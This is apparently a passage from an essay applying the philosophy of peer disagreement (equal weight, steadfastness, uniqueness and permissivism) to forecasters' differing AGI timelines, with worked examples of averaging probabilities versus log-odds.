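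High confidence isn't always enough to justify dismissing someone who disagrees. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that add up to its entry number. A man adds the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds that it lost, as the odds gave him good reason to expect. She adds them and says she won. If she isn't joking, he should become far less certain, because she also knew the odds and is just as good at addition. Similarly, a sceptic can't defend a very low probability of early AGI just by saying it was well justified before the disagreement, if the other side also knew the reasons for it.

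### A rule that not everyone accepts

The equal weight view seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does should lose confidence in it when a peer disagrees. Christensen more or less accepts this. He told the magazine 3:16 AM that he would be significantly more confident in his view if all the excellent philosophers in his field endorsed it. He also suspected that he was a bit more confident than his view allowed.

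In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus replies by distinguishing what we learn from people's reports from what we can grasp directly. If we can see directly that the equal-weight view is correct, we may not have to give it up when a peer disagrees. But a critic may feel she sees just as directly that it is false.

A simpler reply is that someone can doubt a rule and still give it some weight. Suppose a forecaster who gives early AGI a 1% chance meets a peer who gives it 50%. Under a simple version of equal weight, she should move to the average, 25.5%, while under steadfastness she can stay at 1%. If the philosophers' disagreement leaves her evenly divided between the two rules, she might settle at about 13%. This method is rough, but it still makes her estimate about 13 times higher.

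### Timelines as a tangled controversy

Elga thinks people can give their peers' opinions equal weight without giving up most of their convictions, even though they disagree with clever friends about almost every difficult subject. His reason is that controversial questions are connected. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls and about the role of rights in ethics. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer.

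Elga says that if Ann set aside her views on all of these questions at once, she would have too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but her opinion about whether mathematical skill helps with ethics is part of the ethical outlook she has set aside. In a disagreement this deep, the equal weight view therefore gives no answer about whether to treat Beth as an equal.

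Narayanan and Kokotajlo come fairly close to this. They disagree about what intelligence is, what limits AI progress and how fast technology spreads. Unlike Ann, Narayanan can check Kokotajlo's predictions against results. But he doesn't think rapid progress in AI models counts against his view, so he may not think that predicting that progress accurately makes someone a good judge of when AI will transform the economy.

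Disputes over timelines are less tangled than political ones in other respects. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams wrote a joint statement, and the beliefs of AI experts in Field's survey clustered only loosely. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree about even more, and Erdil traces their dispute largely to a single question about automated research, so they have plenty of common ground from which to judge each other. Elga accepts that people in this position should give each other's views significant weight. His argument therefore gives Kokotajlo and Erdil much less reason to discount each other's views than it gives Kokotajlo and Narayanan.

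Critics worry that Elga's view permits dogmatism, since under it people should defer mostly to those who already agree with them. Elga answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. His view covers only how much disagreement itself should move someone who has heard the arguments and remains unpersuaded. He also thinks it requires far more deference than most people show.

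One uncomfortable consequence, according to Elga, is that you should become *more* confident when someone disagrees with you if you think they are wrong often enough about related questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI is near, and thinks her opponent gets such questions right only 40% of the time. When he says it is far, she should move to 69%. If he starts at 40% and thinks the same of her, he should move to 31% when she says it is near. But saying that a careful forecaster does worse than a coin toss is an extraordinary claim, and neither could support it without results from questions already settled.

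In the deepest disagreements, neither side is justified in ignoring the other just because there is no verdict on whether they are equals. If Narayanan can't say how reliable Kokotajlo is apart from everything they dispute, he can't say how reliable he is himself either, so he hasn't shown that he is the more reliable of the two.

### Reasons to trust one forecaster more

A forecaster can reasonably trust herself more than her opponent if her reason for doing so is independent of their dispute. One way to check is to ask whether she would accept the same reason if it counted against her side.

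A forecasting record does well by this test because both sides can look up the results without first settling their dispute. Records so far don't clearly favor either side. Even if they did, the two sides could still disagree about the record's relevance, because someone who expects obstacles to appear only in the 2030s will doubt that success with questions about 2025 carries over to AGI.

Technical knowledge has the same weakness. We can find out who has trained large models without first deciding when AGI will arrive, but each side's standard for whose opinion counts favors its own members. Someone who thinks AI research will determine the date will value engineers' opinions most, while Narayanan has more reason to value knowledge of how organizations adopt technology.

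Both sides can also accept a person's salary as a fact, but people tend to be selective in using it to judge forecasts. Anyone who discounts Hassabis's early date for AGI because he runs an AI company should give extra weight to the late date from Erdil, who works for the same company. They should also give extra weight to an academic who expects AGI soon even though a later date would suit her career.

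Access to unreleased models gives people more evidence but doesn't improve their judgment. It is a good reason for outsiders to move towards insiders' views, provided that insiders agree with one another. Kokotajlo can't use it to discount Erdil's view, because Erdil is the insider of the two. In Christensen's example of two pollsters, the one with the slightly larger sample can favor her own result, but she should still move a good way towards the other's.

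A small advantage therefore justifies only a small departure from equal weight. Suppose our forecaster at 1% has good independent reasons to think that she is right in 60% of her disagreements with the one at 50%. If she weights their forecasts 60/40, she gets 20.6%, not much below the 25.5% she would get if she considered him a peer.

### Whether the evidence permits more than one answer

Even if Kokotajlo and Erdil are peers, they may both be reasonable even though they disagree. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence in a claim. Permissivism is the view that it can justify several. Kelly notes that in Bayesian terms, uniqueness means that only one prior is fully rational. That goes further than Aumann's theorem, which assumes only that people share a prior. Kelly says that even Bayesians who place strict limits on priors usually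 reject uniqueness.

In one of Kelly's examples, two people have the same evidence. One thinks a claim is 70% likely, the other thinks it slightly less likely, and each considers the other's figure reasonable. It is hard to see why either should have to change their mind on learning of the other's figure. Kelly concludes that anyone who accepts equal weight must also accept uniqueness.

Christensen finds uniqueness attractive but doesn't think his view needs it. Even if the evidence permits a range of answers, the range has limits, and two people whose answers are far apart have some reason to think at least one of them is outside it. He also has a challenge for permissivists. Suppose a forecaster gives more weight to trends and her colleague gives more to base rates. If she thinks his weighting produces equally accurate forecasts, she has no reason to expect hers to be closer to the truth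 this time. If she thinks his is less accurate, it is hard to see why she calls it equally reasonable. A permissivist can reply that nobody can estimate which weighting is more accurate without relying on a prior, but then the forecaster can't expect her estimate to persuade her colleague.

The charge of irrationality depends on who is right about this. If uniqueness is true and Kokotajlo and Erdil have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If the evidence permits any answer from 10 to 60% to Patel's question about an intelligence explosion, both their answers fall within the range and neither has necessarily made a mistake. A sceptic who answered 0.01% would still be far outside it. Permissivists therefore have to say how wide the range is before they can defend anyone in particular, and there is no agreed way to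 measure it. If some of the evidence is private, both men could be rational even if uniqueness is true.

### What a compromise looks like in numbers

Suppose one forecaster gives early AGI a 1% chance, another gives it 50%, and they decide to meet in the middle. They could average their probabilities, which gives 25.5%. Or they could average their log-odds (the logarithms of their odds), which is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, so the result is odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%.

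| Method | Result | Likelihood ratio needed to move the forecaster at 1% | Likelihood ratio needed to move the forecaster at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 25.5% | 34 in favor | 2.9 against |
| Average the log-odds | 9% | 10 in favor | 10 against |

If the two forecasters average their probabilities, the sceptic has to move as if she had seen much stronger evidence than the other forecaster had. That makes sense if one of them has the right model of AI progress and they have no idea which, because each model then has a 50% chance of being correct and the overall probability is the average of the two. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if both are roughly estimating how strongly the same evidence points one way, and each is as likely to be too high as too low by a given factor.

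The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of early AGI. If they average their log-odds, they get about 50% whether they average before or after updating on the result. If they average their probabilities, they get 77% by averaging first and 50% by updating first. The 77% is defensible if only one model is right, because the result also supports the model that made early AGI more likely.

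Averaging log-odds has the drawback of giving extremely confident people great influence. If the sceptic had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the compromise would have fallen from 9% to 1%, while the average of the probabilities would have stayed at about 25%. If someone had said 0%, the log-odds compromise would have been 0%, whatever anyone else thought.

The choice of averaging method makes little difference for Kokotajlo and Erdil. If we take their figures as 50% and 15%, averaging the probabilities gives 32.5% and averaging the log-odds gives about 30%. Either way, Erdil would roughly double his estimate, and Kokotajlo would no longer think an early intelligence explosion more likely than not.

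Elga warns that equal weight doesn't always mean averaging. Suppose two people both start at 20%, and each sees a different result with a likelihood ratio of 2. Both move to 33%, so their average is also 33%. But if they pool the two results, their odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, and both should move to 50%. Averaging is better suited to people who have already shared their evidence and still disagree about what it supports.

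Averaging two forecasters' whole timelines gives a different result from averaging their medians. Suppose one forecaster puts 90% on AGI arriving between 2027 and 2030 and 10% on 2051 to 2070, and another does the reverse. Their medians are 2029 and 2059, so the average of the medians is 2044, a year in which both are certain that AGI won't arrive. Averaging their probabilities for each period gives a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance after 2050. A government could prepare for both possibilities, but it would gain little by preparing for 2044.

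When forecasts are less extreme, their medians leave out less. The invented forecasters S and L had medians of 2034 and 2055, which average to late 2044, and averaging their whole timelines gives a median only about two years earlier. But someone deciding what to do before 2031 would want to know that the averaged timeline gives AGI a 22.5% chance by then. The equivalent of log-odds averaging for a whole timeline is to multiply the two probabilities in each period, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. That reduces the chance to about 16%. Both methods still work if one person gives "never" a 60% chance and so has no median year to average.
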